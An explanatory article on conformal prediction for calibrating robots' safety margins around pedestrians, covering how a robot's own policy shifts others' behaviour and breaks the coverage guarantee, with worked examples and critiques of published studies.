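# Calibrated forecasts when a robot's own plans change how others move

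## How a robot turns forecast errors into a safety margin

Delivery robots, self-driving cars and warehouse vehicles move among people and machines that they do not control. Such a robot usually has a forecaster, often a neural network trained on recorded motion, that predicts where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path that keeps clear of the predicted positions. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so the planner adds a safety margin. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the size of that margin from the forecaster's past errors. It can guarantee, for example, that real positions will stay within the margin in at least 90% of runs, with almost no assumptions about how the forecaster works or how people move. However, the guarantee requires new runs to resemble past ones, and a robot that acts on the margin can make them differ because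 people and drivers respond to what it does. Researchers in robotics and statistics have proposed several ways to restore the guarantee.

The simplest case has one robot, a car, and one pedestrian. The *other agents* are the people, vehicles or robots that the planning robot does not control, here just the pedestrian. An *episode* is one run from start to goal, such as one drive through a junction. The car's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions, including the margin it plans with. At every time step the forecaster outputs the pedestrian's likely positions over the next few steps, and the planner has to keep the car at least a fixed distance ε, say half a metre, from the pedestrian's real position. Because the planner has only the forecast, it keeps the car at least ε + r from the forecast position, where the extra radius r is the *margin*. The car can come too close when the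 forecast is off if r is too small, but a margin that is too large forces it into long detours or leaves it with no path at all.

### Sorting past errors

To choose r, an engineer first needs a *score* that measures how wrong a forecast was (statisticians call it a nonconformity score). For a single forecast, the natural score is the distance between the pedestrian's forecast and actual positions. Most roboticists then use split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes for prediction problems of any kind. For the car, it works as follows.

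1. Divide the recorded episodes into two sets and train the forecaster on one of them.
2. Run the trained forecaster on the N episodes of the other set, the calibration set, and compute one score for each episode.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
4. Set r to the ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the *miscoverage* the engineer will accept, the share of new episodes in which the real motion may leave the margin. The remaining share, 1−α, is the target *coverage*.

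The episodes are split because a forecaster fits its training data better than new data, so errors on the training episodes would make the margin too small.

If N = 99 and α = 0.1, then (99+1) × 0.9 = 90, so r is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.7 metres, the car keeps 1.2 metres away from the forecast position.

The 90% coverage comes from exchangeability. Scores are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent data. If the new episode's score is exchangeable with the 99 old ones and there are no ties, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or less, at most 89 old scores lie below it, so it is no larger than r, the 90th smallest old score. If its rank is 91 or more, at least 90 old scores lie below it, so it exceeds r. The new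 score therefore stays within the margin with 90% probability, and ties can only raise that probability.

The "+1" in the formula counts the new episode. With 100 calibration episodes, the formula gives the 91st smallest score, which covers 91 cases in 101, or a little over 90%. The 90th smallest would cover 90 in 101, or 89.1%.

This argument does not depend on pedestrians, the forecaster's design or the shape of the error distribution. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, it holds even when the model fits the data very badly and the sample is small. A bad forecaster makes the car's margin wider but leaves the coverage intact. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 survey for control engineers by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, gives the minimum sample for a finite margin as (1−α)/α calibration episodes, which is 9 for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target.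 With fewer episodes, the formula requires a rank higher than the number of episodes, so the margin becomes infinite.

### One score for a whole path

The safety margin has to hold at every step of a crossing, so a car that is safe at 90% of individual moments is of little use. The steps within one episode are not exchangeable, because a pedestrian's position depends on where they stood an instant ago and forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. The solution is to calibrate on whole episodes, since separate crossings can be exchangeable even if the steps within each depend on one another in complicated ways.

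An engineer can use the union bound to extend a guarantee from single steps to a whole episode. The chance that at least one of T things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so calibrating each step at α/T keeps total miscoverage over T steps to at most α. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses this method. With its 2,000 calibration episodes, 20 steps and α = 0.05, each step gets a tolerance of 0.0025, and the formula gives the 1,996th smallest of the 2,000 errors, which is close to the largest.

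*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaces the T separate scores with one, the largest error anywhere in the episode. If the largest error is at most r, every error is, and one calibration therefore covers the whole path. For 2,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the margin is now the 1,901st smallest of these largest errors, well away from the extreme tail.

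Errors several steps ahead are much bigger than errors one step ahead, so the maximum nearly always comes from the last step, and the resulting r is far too wide for the near future. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore multiplied the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum, with smaller weights for later steps. The margin at a given step is then r divided by that step's weight. The weights have to come from episodes outside the calibration set, because weights tuned on the calibration episodes would fit those episodes better than the new one, which breaks exchangeability.

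They tested this on pedestrians simulated in ORCA, where walkers steer around each other, forecasting 20 steps over 2.5 seconds with a 95% coverage target. They used 50 of the 646 episodes to set the weights and calibrated on the rest. Averaged over 100 random splits, the weighted maximum covered 95.6% of whole paths and the union bound covered 99.5%. The union bound's extra coverage comes from wider circles around every forecast, which leave the car less room to move. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extends the same method to crowds by building one normalised region over all agents and time steps.

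### The margin inside the planner

The 2022 paper by Lindemann and colleagues is the standard reference for putting such margins into a planner. Their planner uses model predictive control, which replans by repeated optimisation. At each time step it searches for the sequence of steering and acceleration commands that scores best on a measure such as speed or distance from the goal. The sequence must respect the car's dynamics and physical limits and keep the car at least ε + r from each forecast position up to some horizon. The car carries out only the first command, then observes where everyone is, makes a new forecast and solves the problem again.

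Safety follows from the triangle inequality. The distance from the car to the real pedestrian is at least the distance from the car to the forecast position, minus the forecast error. The planner keeps the car at least ε + r from the forecast position, so if the error is at most r, the car is at least ε from the pedestrian. By calibration, the errors stay within r for a whole episode with probability at least 1−α, and in those episodes the car always keeps its distance. The share of safe episodes can be higher than the coverage, because an error larger than r causes no danger when the pedestrian has walked away from the car.

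Replanning also reduces what the proof requires. Because the car executes only one command before observing again, the guarantee depends only on the margins for one step ahead. The wider margins further out keep the car from reaching positions where it has no safe move. In 500 simulated runs, the car that replanned had an average cost of 367.1, compared with 414 for a car that planned once at the start and followed that plan without updating it.

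The theorem holds only if the optimisation has a solution at every time step. If the circles around the forecasts fill the whole crossing, no permitted path exists and the guarantee no longer applies. Lindemann and colleagues assumed that a solution always exists, which is reasonable when forecasts change slowly, but the later survey still lists the problem as not fully solved.

In the first of their two experiments, with three ORCA pedestrians, 498 of 500 test paths stayed within the margins, while the 95% target required about 475. In the second, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA and broke the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. This second result is weaker evidence for the theorem than a 1% failure rate would normally be, because the car ran for 60 planning steps on margins calibrated for 30. The team also used the smallest margin found at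 any time in the episode for each look-ahead distance, and let the planner violate the constraint slightly when it could find no other solution. The extra width from the union bound probably made up for these departures.

### Marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees

The 90% in the worked example is an average over two sources of chance, the new episode and the calibration set. Statisticians call this a *marginal* guarantee. If many engineers each collected their own 99 episodes, set a margin from them and tried it on one new episode, the margin would hold for nine in ten of them. But a single engineer has one calibration set and will use the resulting margin for thousands of episodes. The true coverage of that margin is a fixed number, which may be less than 90%.

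The margin's true coverage, meaning the share of new episodes it covers, varies with the calibration set. According to the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, if scores vary continuously, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. For N = 99 and α = 0.1, the distribution has parameters 90 and 10, a mean of 0.9, and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Under this distribution, about 46% of calibration sets produce a margin that covers fewer than 90% of new episodes, and about 6% produce one that covers fewer than 85%. More calibration data narrows the spread.

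A *calibration-conditional* guarantee adds a second tolerance δ. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the margin computed from that set covers at least 1−α of new episodes. Vladimir Vovk showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that split conformal prediction already has such a property without modification, though with some slack. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) gives a formula for the slack, showing that the true miscoverage exceeds α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability at most δ.

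An engineer who wants the full 1−α coverage can enlarge the margin by choosing the score at level 1−α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) instead of 1−α. For N = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is the 940th smallest score, where the ordinary recipe takes the 901st. For N = 99, the corrected level is above 1 and the margin is infinite. This comes more from the formula, which rests on a general-purpose inequality, than from the data. Under the Beta distribution, the 95th smallest of 99 scores, five ranks above the ordinary choice, has true coverage below 0.9 for only about 2.5% of calibration sets. That figure requires the episodes to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

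Both guarantees still average over the kinds of episode the car will meet. If one crossing in seven happens at night, a margin that covers 95% of daytime crossings and 60% of night-time ones has 90% coverage overall. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes coverage conditional on the calibration sample, which is achievable, from coverage for each individual input, which in general is not.

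### The premise about other agents

All of this requires the new episode to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes. For a robot that moves among people, that includes assuming that its behaviour doesn't affect theirs, so a pedestrian walks the same way whatever a car does. The first assumption in Lindemann and colleagues' 2022 paper is that the robot's commands and resulting path do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories.

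They defended the assumption as approximately true in many applications, such as a car that drives so cautiously that pedestrians carry on as before. They also conceded in a remark that a robot that comes too close to a pedestrian may change how that pedestrian moves, and left a thorough treatment for later. Their experiments could not test this because the planner ran against pedestrian paths from a test set generated beforehand, which could not change in response to the car. The 2024 survey offers much the same defence, that interaction is usually small when the safety margins are conservative. But calibration sets the margin as small as past errors allow, so a forecaster that did better on the old data lets the car drive closer to pedestrians, which makes it less plausible that none of them will react.

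## How acting on the forecast breaks the calibration

A car that calibrates its margin on earlier drives and then plans with that margin has changed its policy. If pedestrians react to the way a car drives, they may now walk differently from the pedestrians in the calibration data. A change in other agents' behaviour caused by a change in the robot's policy is a *policy-induced shift*. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call it an endogenous distribution shift, because it starts inside the system that the engineer is calibrating. They draw on performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues developed in 2020 for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. For instance, a published traffic forecast may lead drivers to take a different road.

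### Shifts with other causes

Many shifts have causes other than the robot's own plans. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning under changed conditions, lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms among them. Fog or a move to another city changes how people walk, regardless of the margin the car uses. The engineer can collect episodes in the new conditions and needs to recalibrate only once.

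Recalibrating is harder when the robot's own policy causes the shift. The new data give a new margin, which changes how the car drives, and pedestrians respond to that change too. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. To find out whether the policy or something else is causing a shift, an engineer can toss a coin before each episode to choose between the old and new policies, at the same junction and in the same weeks. Weather and season then affect both policies alike, so any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the policy.

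Dependence between time steps is a separate problem from policy-induced shift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, distinguish data whose distribution drifts from data points that depend on one another. Scoring each episode as a whole handles dependence within an episode, including a pedestrian's reactions to where the car was a moment ago. It does not correct for a policy-induced shift, which is a difference between episodes.

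### The argument, premise by premise

1. Other agents' motion depends on what the robot does.
2. What the robot does depends on its policy, which includes the margin.
3. The distribution of scores therefore depends on the margin.
4. The engineer computes the margin from scores recorded under a different policy, or with no robot present.
5. The robot then plans with the computed margin.
6. The new score therefore comes from a different distribution than the calibration scores, and it is no longer equally likely to hold any rank among them.

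Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues express premise 1 as an equation in which a pedestrian's next position depends on their current position, the car's position, the car's command and a random term for the pedestrian's intentions. Planners that assume no interaction leave out the car's position and command. This assumption is still common. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) adopts it explicitly because it prevents distribution shift and so keeps the coverage guarantee. The reasoning is mathematically correct, but the assumption holds only if pedestrians don't react to the car.

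Premise 2 fails when the margin makes no difference to the path. If everyone is on the far pavement, the car takes the same route with a margin of 0.4 metres as with 0.7. Premise 3 can fail even when people react, because the score measures forecast error, and a forecaster that predicts the reaction may be just as accurate as before. People can therefore move differently without changing the distribution of scores, and coverage is affected only if that distribution changes.

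### Why interaction alone does no harm

Suppose the car always plans with a margin of 0.5 metres and the engineer records 99 episodes. The pedestrians dodge, hesitate and wave the car through, and the car responds. The 99 scores are still exchangeable with the score of a hundredth episode under the same policy. Each episode starts from a random draw of who turns up, where they stand and what they intend. The fixed policy and the pedestrians' reactions then turn that draw into a path and a score. If the draws are independent and come from one distribution, the scores are too.

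Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues and Binny and Dixit both treat the episodes recorded under any one policy as exchangeable, even though the other agents react throughout. This requires the policy to stay the same between episodes, but its actions may vary with the situation. It also requires that nothing carry over from one episode to the next. If the same commuters meet the car every morning and gradually learn that it always yields, the later episodes differ from the earlier ones even if the engineer has changed nothing.

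Suppose the 90th smallest of the 99 scores is 0.7 metres. In the next episode, the pedestrian's path will stay within 0.7 metres of its forecast with 90% probability, provided the car keeps planning with a margin of 0.5 metres. This guarantee is valid, but it covers a larger margin than the one the car uses. If the engineer raises the car's margin to 0.7 metres, the car no longer drives under the policy that produced the scores, so the guarantee no longer applies.

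If the calibrated value is below the margin in use, the engineer can leave the policy alone. For example, if a car already plans with a margin of 0.8 metres and the calibrated value is 0.7, the 0.8-metre margin covers at least 90% of episodes, apart from the sampling error of any calibration set. Reducing the margin to 0.7 to save time would change the policy, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

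### Three ways to end up with the wrong data

An engineer may calibrate the forecasts on recordings of pedestrians at a crossing with no robot, or on paths generated in advance, as Lindemann and colleagues did in their 2022 experiments. Adding the robot is then itself a change of policy. It would meet pedestrians who behave differently from those in the calibration data, even if the engineer chose the margin without looking at that data.

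Calibration data can come from a robot that was following an old policy. Binny and Dixit describe the usual sequence, in which an engineer gathers data with a controller that has no margin, computes a margin, and then deploys a controller that uses it. The data therefore show how people react to a robot that passes closer to them than the new one will. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Data from that crossing are not exchangeable with a new episode in which the car accelerates.

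If a new policy replaces the old one for an unrelated reason, such as a software update, the calibration scores and the new score have different distributions but are independent of each other. If the policy changes because of the margin, the scores also become dependent, because the calibration scores determine how the car drives and so influence the new score. Another set of 99 episodes would have given a different margin, and different reactions to it.

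The 2024 survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes the same difficulty for robots that estimate positions from camera images. The images depend on where the robot has gone, so if its commands depend on the error bounds computed for its estimates, those bounds are no longer valid. A robot can therefore shift its own data even when no people are present.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

A simple bound on the loss uses the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024), a paper on people who change their behaviour strategically, defines this distance as the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

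Call the old distribution of scores P and the new one Q, and take any margin r. "The score is at most r" is an event, so its probability under Q is at least its probability under P minus the distance:

Q(score ≤ r) ≥ P(score ≤ r) − TV(P, Q).

The margin varies with the calibration set. Averaged over calibration sets recorded under the old policy, coverage under P is at least 1−α, the ordinary conformal guarantee. Average coverage under the new policy is therefore at least 1−α−TV(P, Q). *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise averages over both the calibration scores and the new score. If the calibration data also determine the new policy, Q varies with the calibration set, and the bound uses the average of TV(P, Q) over those sets.

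If the new policy changes how one pedestrian in 20 walks and the other 19 walk as before, the total variation distance between the old and new scores is at most 0.05, and a 90% margin still covers at least 85% of episodes. Coverage can fall much further when everyone's behaviour changes slightly. Suppose the old scores are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.70 metres, so the 90% margin is 0.69 metres, and the new policy adds 5 centimetres to every score. Half of each distribution now lies outside the other, so the distance is 0.5 and the lower bound on coverage is 40%. True coverage is also 40%, because only scores between 0.65 and 0.69 metres fall within the margin, so no better bound is possible from the distance alone.

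If the new policy had made every score 5 centimetres smaller, the distance would again be 0.5 and the bound 40%, but actual coverage would be 100%. The bound doesn't distinguish between scores rising and falling, and it doesn't measure how far they move in metres. In the harmful case, an extra 5 centimetres of margin would restore the full 90% coverage, although the distance between the distributions makes the shift look drastic.

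Barber and colleagues proved a more general bound that needs no assumption about how the data points are related. For each calibration episode, it measures the distance between the sequence of scores and the same sequence with that episode and the new one swapped, then averages these distances. When the episodes are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between the two episodes' distributions, so the simple bound can be up to twice as tight where it applies. Barber and colleagues also showed that comparing scores is never worse than comparing full trajectories, and is often far better, because two sets of pedestrian paths may be easy to tell apart even when the forecast errors on them are similar.

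The total variation distance also counts differences that have no effect on a margin. If the old scores fell on even centimetres and the new ones on odd centimetres, the distance would be 1, although coverage would hardly change. Coverage depends only on the probability that the score is at most some margin r, so the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is enough to bound the loss. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives bounds based on this distance. In one of its examples, the total variation bound allows a coverage loss of 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still yields an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

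An engineer can rarely calculate any of these bounds before deployment. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating the total variation distance impractical without the densities of the two distributions. The engineer also has no scores from the new distribution until the car has driven with the new margin, and can then calibrate on them directly.

### The margin that each margin requires

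The *required margin* T(r) is the margin needed to reach the target coverage when the robot plans with margin r. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues define it as the true 1−α quantile of the score under the policy the planner produces for r. Calibrating on episodes driven with margin r estimates T(r), with some sampling error. T depends on the planner, the forecaster and the place, so retraining the forecaster changes it. A margin r is large enough if T(r) ≤ r.

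T might rise with r. For example, a car with a wide margin brakes early, some pedestrians take this as an invitation and hurry across, and a forecaster that expected them to wait makes larger errors. If T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r, in metres, an engineer who calibrates on a car with no margin finds T(0) = 0.4 and deploys a margin of 0.4. But T(0.4) = 0.6, so the margin is 20 centimetres too small. The loss of coverage depends on the spread of the scores. If the scores are now spread evenly between 0 and 0.67 metres, a margin of 0.4 covers about 60% of episodes instead of the 90% the engineer expects.

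T might also fall as r grows. Pedestrians who see a car coming close step aside, which the forecaster did not expect, while those who have plenty of room walk straight on. If T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r, calibrating on a car with no margin gives 1.2 metres, but once the car plans with that margin it needs only half as much, T(1.2) = 0.6 metres. Nobody is in danger, but the car makes long detours and may find no path at all.

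A falling T is not always on the safe side, because the direction of the error also depends on the margin the car had during calibration:

| Required margin (metres) | Margin during calibration | Margin computed and deployed | Margin then required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 too small |
| T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 too large |
| T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 too large |
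| T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 too small |

In the last row, a cautious car met calm pedestrians, the forecasts were good, and the engineer concluded that a small margin would be enough. The car then drove closer, and the pedestrians were no longer calm. Calibrating without the robot is an extreme version of this, since people have as much room as they want when no car is present. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and a margin computed without the car covered almost none of the later episodes.

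Sampling error can make the shortfall in the last row worse. If the calibration set gives 0.5 metres where the true value was 0.6, the car drives closer still and needs 0.95 metres, so it is short by 45 centimetres instead of 30. The 10-centimetre calibration error has added 15 centimetres to the shortfall. With the rising function, the same error adds only 5 centimetres, because a smaller margin also lowers the required one. An engineer who calibrates at r = 0 and gets 0.3 metres where the true value was 0.4 ends up 25 centimetres short instead of 20.

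### Is the interaction small?

In their 2024 survey, Lindemann and colleagues claim that interaction is usually small under conservative margins. They model the other agents' next state as the sum of how they would move anyway and how they react to the robot, such as a push that keeps them clear of it. If the reaction term is small, they do not expect the guarantees to "degrade dramatically". In terms of T, they are claiming that the function is nearly flat over the margins a cautious robot would use.

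This is partly plausible, because a car that keeps its distance does disturb the pedestrian less in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' simulation. The push on the pedestrian is 1/(1+d²) metres per second at a distance of d metres, assuming their units are metres and seconds. At 1 metre the push is 0.5 metres per second, equal to the pedestrian's original walking speed, and at 3 metres it is 0.1.

But the score measures displacement, which builds up over time. An episode in that simulation lasts 5 seconds. If the car stayed 3 metres away throughout, the small push would still move the pedestrian half a metre from a forecast that ignores it, which is a large error when the car has to keep only 0.8 metres of separation. If the planner makes a new forecast every tenth of a second, the push moves the pedestrian only about 1 centimetre between forecasts. The survey's argument is therefore much stronger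 for a robot that keeps replanning and whose safety depends on forecasts one step ahead than for one that commits to a whole path at the start.

In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) were among the few to check the assumption with data. Their filter adjusts the actions of an existing navigation controller so that the robot stays outside the margins. They sorted simulated test episodes into four groups by the closest distance between any two agents: under 1.5 metres, 1.5 to 2.5, 2.5 to 3.5, and over 3.5. The forecast errors looked almost identical in the three nearer groups and somewhat different in the farthest. They gave the farthest group less weight because it had fewer episodes, and concluded that interaction causes no significant shift in the errors.

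That comparison is weak evidence. The farthest group is closest to having no interaction, so it is the natural reference for the other three, but it is the one that differs. All the groups come from the same set of test trajectories, so they compare close encounters with distant ones, while the assumption is about what happens when the robot's policy changes. The forecasts also reached at most 0.7 seconds ahead, which leaves little time for a reaction to build up.

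In another of their results, 99% of cases stayed inside the interval with the filter running, which matched the target. The margins therefore worked under the policy that used them. However, the filter imitates the original controller as closely as it can, and in the runs with four other agents it increased the robot's distance from them only from 2.84 to 3.06 metres. A policy change this small should produce only a small shift.

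Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues found another setting where the shift stayed small, a quadcopter flying among five others. Even the rules that made no allowance for the shift avoided every collision in their test flights. They attribute the small shift to the other five having trained together, all following the same collision-avoiding policy. Those aircraft had therefore learned to fly among cautious neighbours, and a somewhat more or less cautious one changed their behaviour little.

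The weakest part of the survey's argument is its assumption that the margin will be conservative, since calibrating on undisturbed pedestrians, who are easy to forecast, gives a small one. Even a wide margin doesn't solve the problem if T rises, as it does when people take advantage of a car that always gives way. On a crowded pavement, the robot may be unable to keep its distance. Pedestrians also haven't trained alongside the robot, as the quadcopters had.

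## Calibrating on simulated reactions to the planned motion

Scores from pedestrians who have never met the robot, or who met it under an old policy, are the wrong ones for calibration. Interaction-aware calibration uses scores from people responding to the plan the robot is about to follow, and the robot's computer simulates these people because real ones can't rehearse the plan before the robot sets off. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, built a planner that repeats this calibration every time it plans, while the robot is moving through the crowd.

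### Planning, simulating and planning again

The planner uses a neural network that forecasts each person's path from everyone's recent positions, and the simulator ORCA to move the imaginary crowd. Each time the robot plans, it goes through these steps:

1. The network forecasts where each person will be at the next five time steps, which are 0.25 seconds apart.
2. The planner finds a path to the goal with a margin of zero, as if the forecasts were exact.
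3. The simulator starts from everyone's current positions and moves the robot along that path, while the simulated people steer around the robot and each other. It runs several episodes and gives the people different goals in each.
4. The network forecasts the simulated people's motion. For each of the five look-ahead times, the 95th percentile of the forecast errors becomes the margin.
5. The planner finds a new path using these margins.
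6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat with the newest path until the path and margins stop changing, or until a set number of passes is over.

The robot then carries out the beginning of the last path, observes where people really are, and starts again from step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 estimate T(r), the margin required when the robot plans with margin r, before any real person has reacted to the plan. If T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r, three passes give margins of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 metres. The robot then drives with a margin of 0.7 metres but needs 0.75, because the simulator has not yet tried the path planned with 0.7.

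The passes may also never settle on one path. Suppose the robot plans to go left around a group, the simulated people react on the left, and the forecasts of their motion get worse there. The wider margins push the next path to the right, where people now react, and the path after that goes left again. To discourage this, Huang and colleagues added a penalty to the planner's cost, equal to 0.5 times the squared distance between the new path and the path from the previous pass, summed over time steps. The cost also includes the squared distance to the goal, with weight 1, and the squared change in velocity between time steps, with weight 5.

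The penalty is mild: if the goal is 5 metres straight ahead, moving one point of the path half a metre sideways adds 0.25 to the goal term and 0.125 to the penalty. The penalty mostly affects the choice between routes that are about equally good, favouring the one the simulator has just tried. The planner must still respect the new margins, so it will switch sides if they block the old route. This means the penalty makes convergence more likely but doesn't ensure it. The theory of repeated recalibration covers the conditions that would.

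### Results in simulated crowds

Huang and colleagues ran 100 test cases in which the robot crossed a space with 10 people, and everyone's starting point and goal were random. The robot and the people had a radius of 0.4 metres and a top speed of 1 metre per second. The tolerance was α = 0.05 for each look-ahead step, so by the union bound a person's whole five-step path should stay within the margins at least 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% of the time. The reported coverage is the share of five-step paths that stayed within the margins, averaged over all 10 people and all time steps of a run.

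They compared their planner with two others. The offline method uses a fixed margin calibrated on simulated people with no robot among them, as in Lindemann and colleagues' 2022 work. The adaptive method widens or narrows the margin during the run according to recent errors. One version averages the misses over the ten people, and the other treats a miss on any person as a miss on everyone. The table gives results for a robot that carries out all five steps of a plan before replanning, and for one that replans after every step. Success means reaching the goal without a collision.

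| Method | Coverage, five steps | Success | Time (s) | Coverage, one step | Success | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0.85 | 99% | 11.35 | 0.82 | 100% | 11.25 |
| Adaptive, average | 0.89 | 99% | 11.60 | 0.91 | 98% | 11.58 |
| Adaptive, worst case | 0.91 | 98% | 11.66 | 0.96 | 96% | 12.95 |
| Simulated reactions | 0.93 | 98% | 11.12 | 0.90 | 97% | 11.33 |

With five steps per plan, simulating reactions gave the highest coverage and the shortest time. With one step per plan, the worst-case adaptive method had higher coverage than simulating reactions but was slower, and the offline method was the fastest and the only one without a failed run. The success rates differ by at most four runs in 100, too few to rank the methods. A robot that made no forecasts and steered by ORCA's own rules also succeeded in 99% of cases, so this crowd was easy to avoid. That robot took 17.48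 seconds.

The offline method's coverage of 0.85 was also above the guaranteed 0.75, so the study doesn't show that ignoring interaction was unsafe in these crowds. It also doesn't show that the offline margins missed their target. If each of the five margins held exactly 95% of the time, all five would hold together between 75% of the time (if the misses never coincided) and 95% (if they always did). Both offline results lie in that range. The gap between 0.85 and 0.93 still suggests that the robot's presence made people harder to forecast.

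The loss here is surprisingly small, given that a margin calibrated without the car covered almost nothing in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' simulation. One likely reason is that the forecasts reach only 1.25 seconds ahead. Another is that the robot adds only one body to a crowd of ten, with the same size and top speed as the others. The average also includes people who never come near the robot, so a method could forecast the closest person badly and still have high coverage.

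Simulation had a clearer advantage when the crowd was small. With five people, the worst-case adaptive method fell below 0.75 in a notable number of runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the method having too few recent errors to learn from. A simulator can produce as many errors as the planner needs.

### What the guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues proved that the robot keeps clear of all N people for T steps with probability at least 1 − αNT. The proof applies the union bound over people and steps to the same triangle inequality as before. For α = 0.05, N = 10 and T = 5, the bound is 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.5, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never negative. The bound is still negative, at −0.25, for five people, the smallest crowd they tested.

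A useful bound would need a much smaller α. Guaranteeing 95% safety with ten people and five steps requires α = 0.001, and therefore at least 999 exchangeable scores. Fewer are needed if each episode gets a single score, Cleaveland and colleagues' weighted maximum taken over all people as well as all steps. The bound is then 1 − α for any number of people, and 19 simulated episodes are enough for a finite margin at 95%.

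Huang and colleagues instead pooled the errors of all people at all moments of the simulated episodes and treated them as exchangeable. But ten people in one episode react to each other, and successive forecasts overlap in time, so if one simulated crowd jams, many errors are large at once. Their planner ran on as few as two simulated episodes, which can give dozens of errors but only two independent samples of crowd behavior.

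The theorem also assumes that the passes have converged, so that the last path provokes the same behaviour as the one before it, and that the planner can find a path. But the planner stops after a set number of passes, three in the settings shown in the table, even if they have not converged. When the margins leave no path, the robot follows its most recent feasible plan, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee lapses if it does so for more than five steps.

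Replanning after every step causes a further mismatch. The simulated people reacted to a robot that followed one plan for the whole forecast, but the real robot may change its plan after a quarter of a second. The authors acknowledge that the 75% bound no longer applies when the robot replans this way, although measured coverage stayed well above 75%.

### When real people differ from simulated ones

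The robot's simulator and the test both moved people by the same rules, called ORCA, in which each agent chooses a velocity that avoids collisions on the assumption that the others are doing the same. The two simulations ran separately, and the robot's version added random changes to people's goals. One pass gave the same coverage as ten, and two simulated episodes gave the same coverage as 64. Huang and colleagues think one pass was enough because ORCA moved the people in both simulations, and they expect that real people would require more passes.

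But more passes only make the plan consistent with the simulated people. Suppose the simulated crowd has T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r, so the passes give margins of 1.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75 metres and settle at 0.8. If real people respond less to the robot's distance, with T(r) = 1.2 − 0.3r, a robot with a margin of 0.8 metres needs 0.96 and is 16 centimetres short. Stopping after the first pass would have been safer, because the robot would have had a margin of 1.2 metres and needed only 0.84.

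As with any other shift, coverage drops by at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the simulated and real scores, both from crowds that meet the same robot policy. Simulation removes the error from calibrating under the wrong policy but adds error from the wrong model of people. An engineer needs recordings of people near the robot to tell which error is larger.

The second kind of error can be large, at least in another field. Engineers use synthetic images to train systems that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from camera images, because real images are scarce. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) calibrated error regions for 90% coverage on 1,000 synthetic images. The regions were about the right size on new synthetic images, but on real images they had to grow by a factor of 1.2 to 13 to regain 90% coverage.

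A more realistic simulator can improve coverage, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) altered synthetic images to look like real ones before calibrating on them, which brought coverage back to its target for α of 0.1 and above. The remaining loss of coverage depends on the gap between scores on the altered images and scores on real ones, which can't be measured without labelled real images. The spacecraft results don't show how large this gap would be for pedestrians, but measuring it would also require real data.

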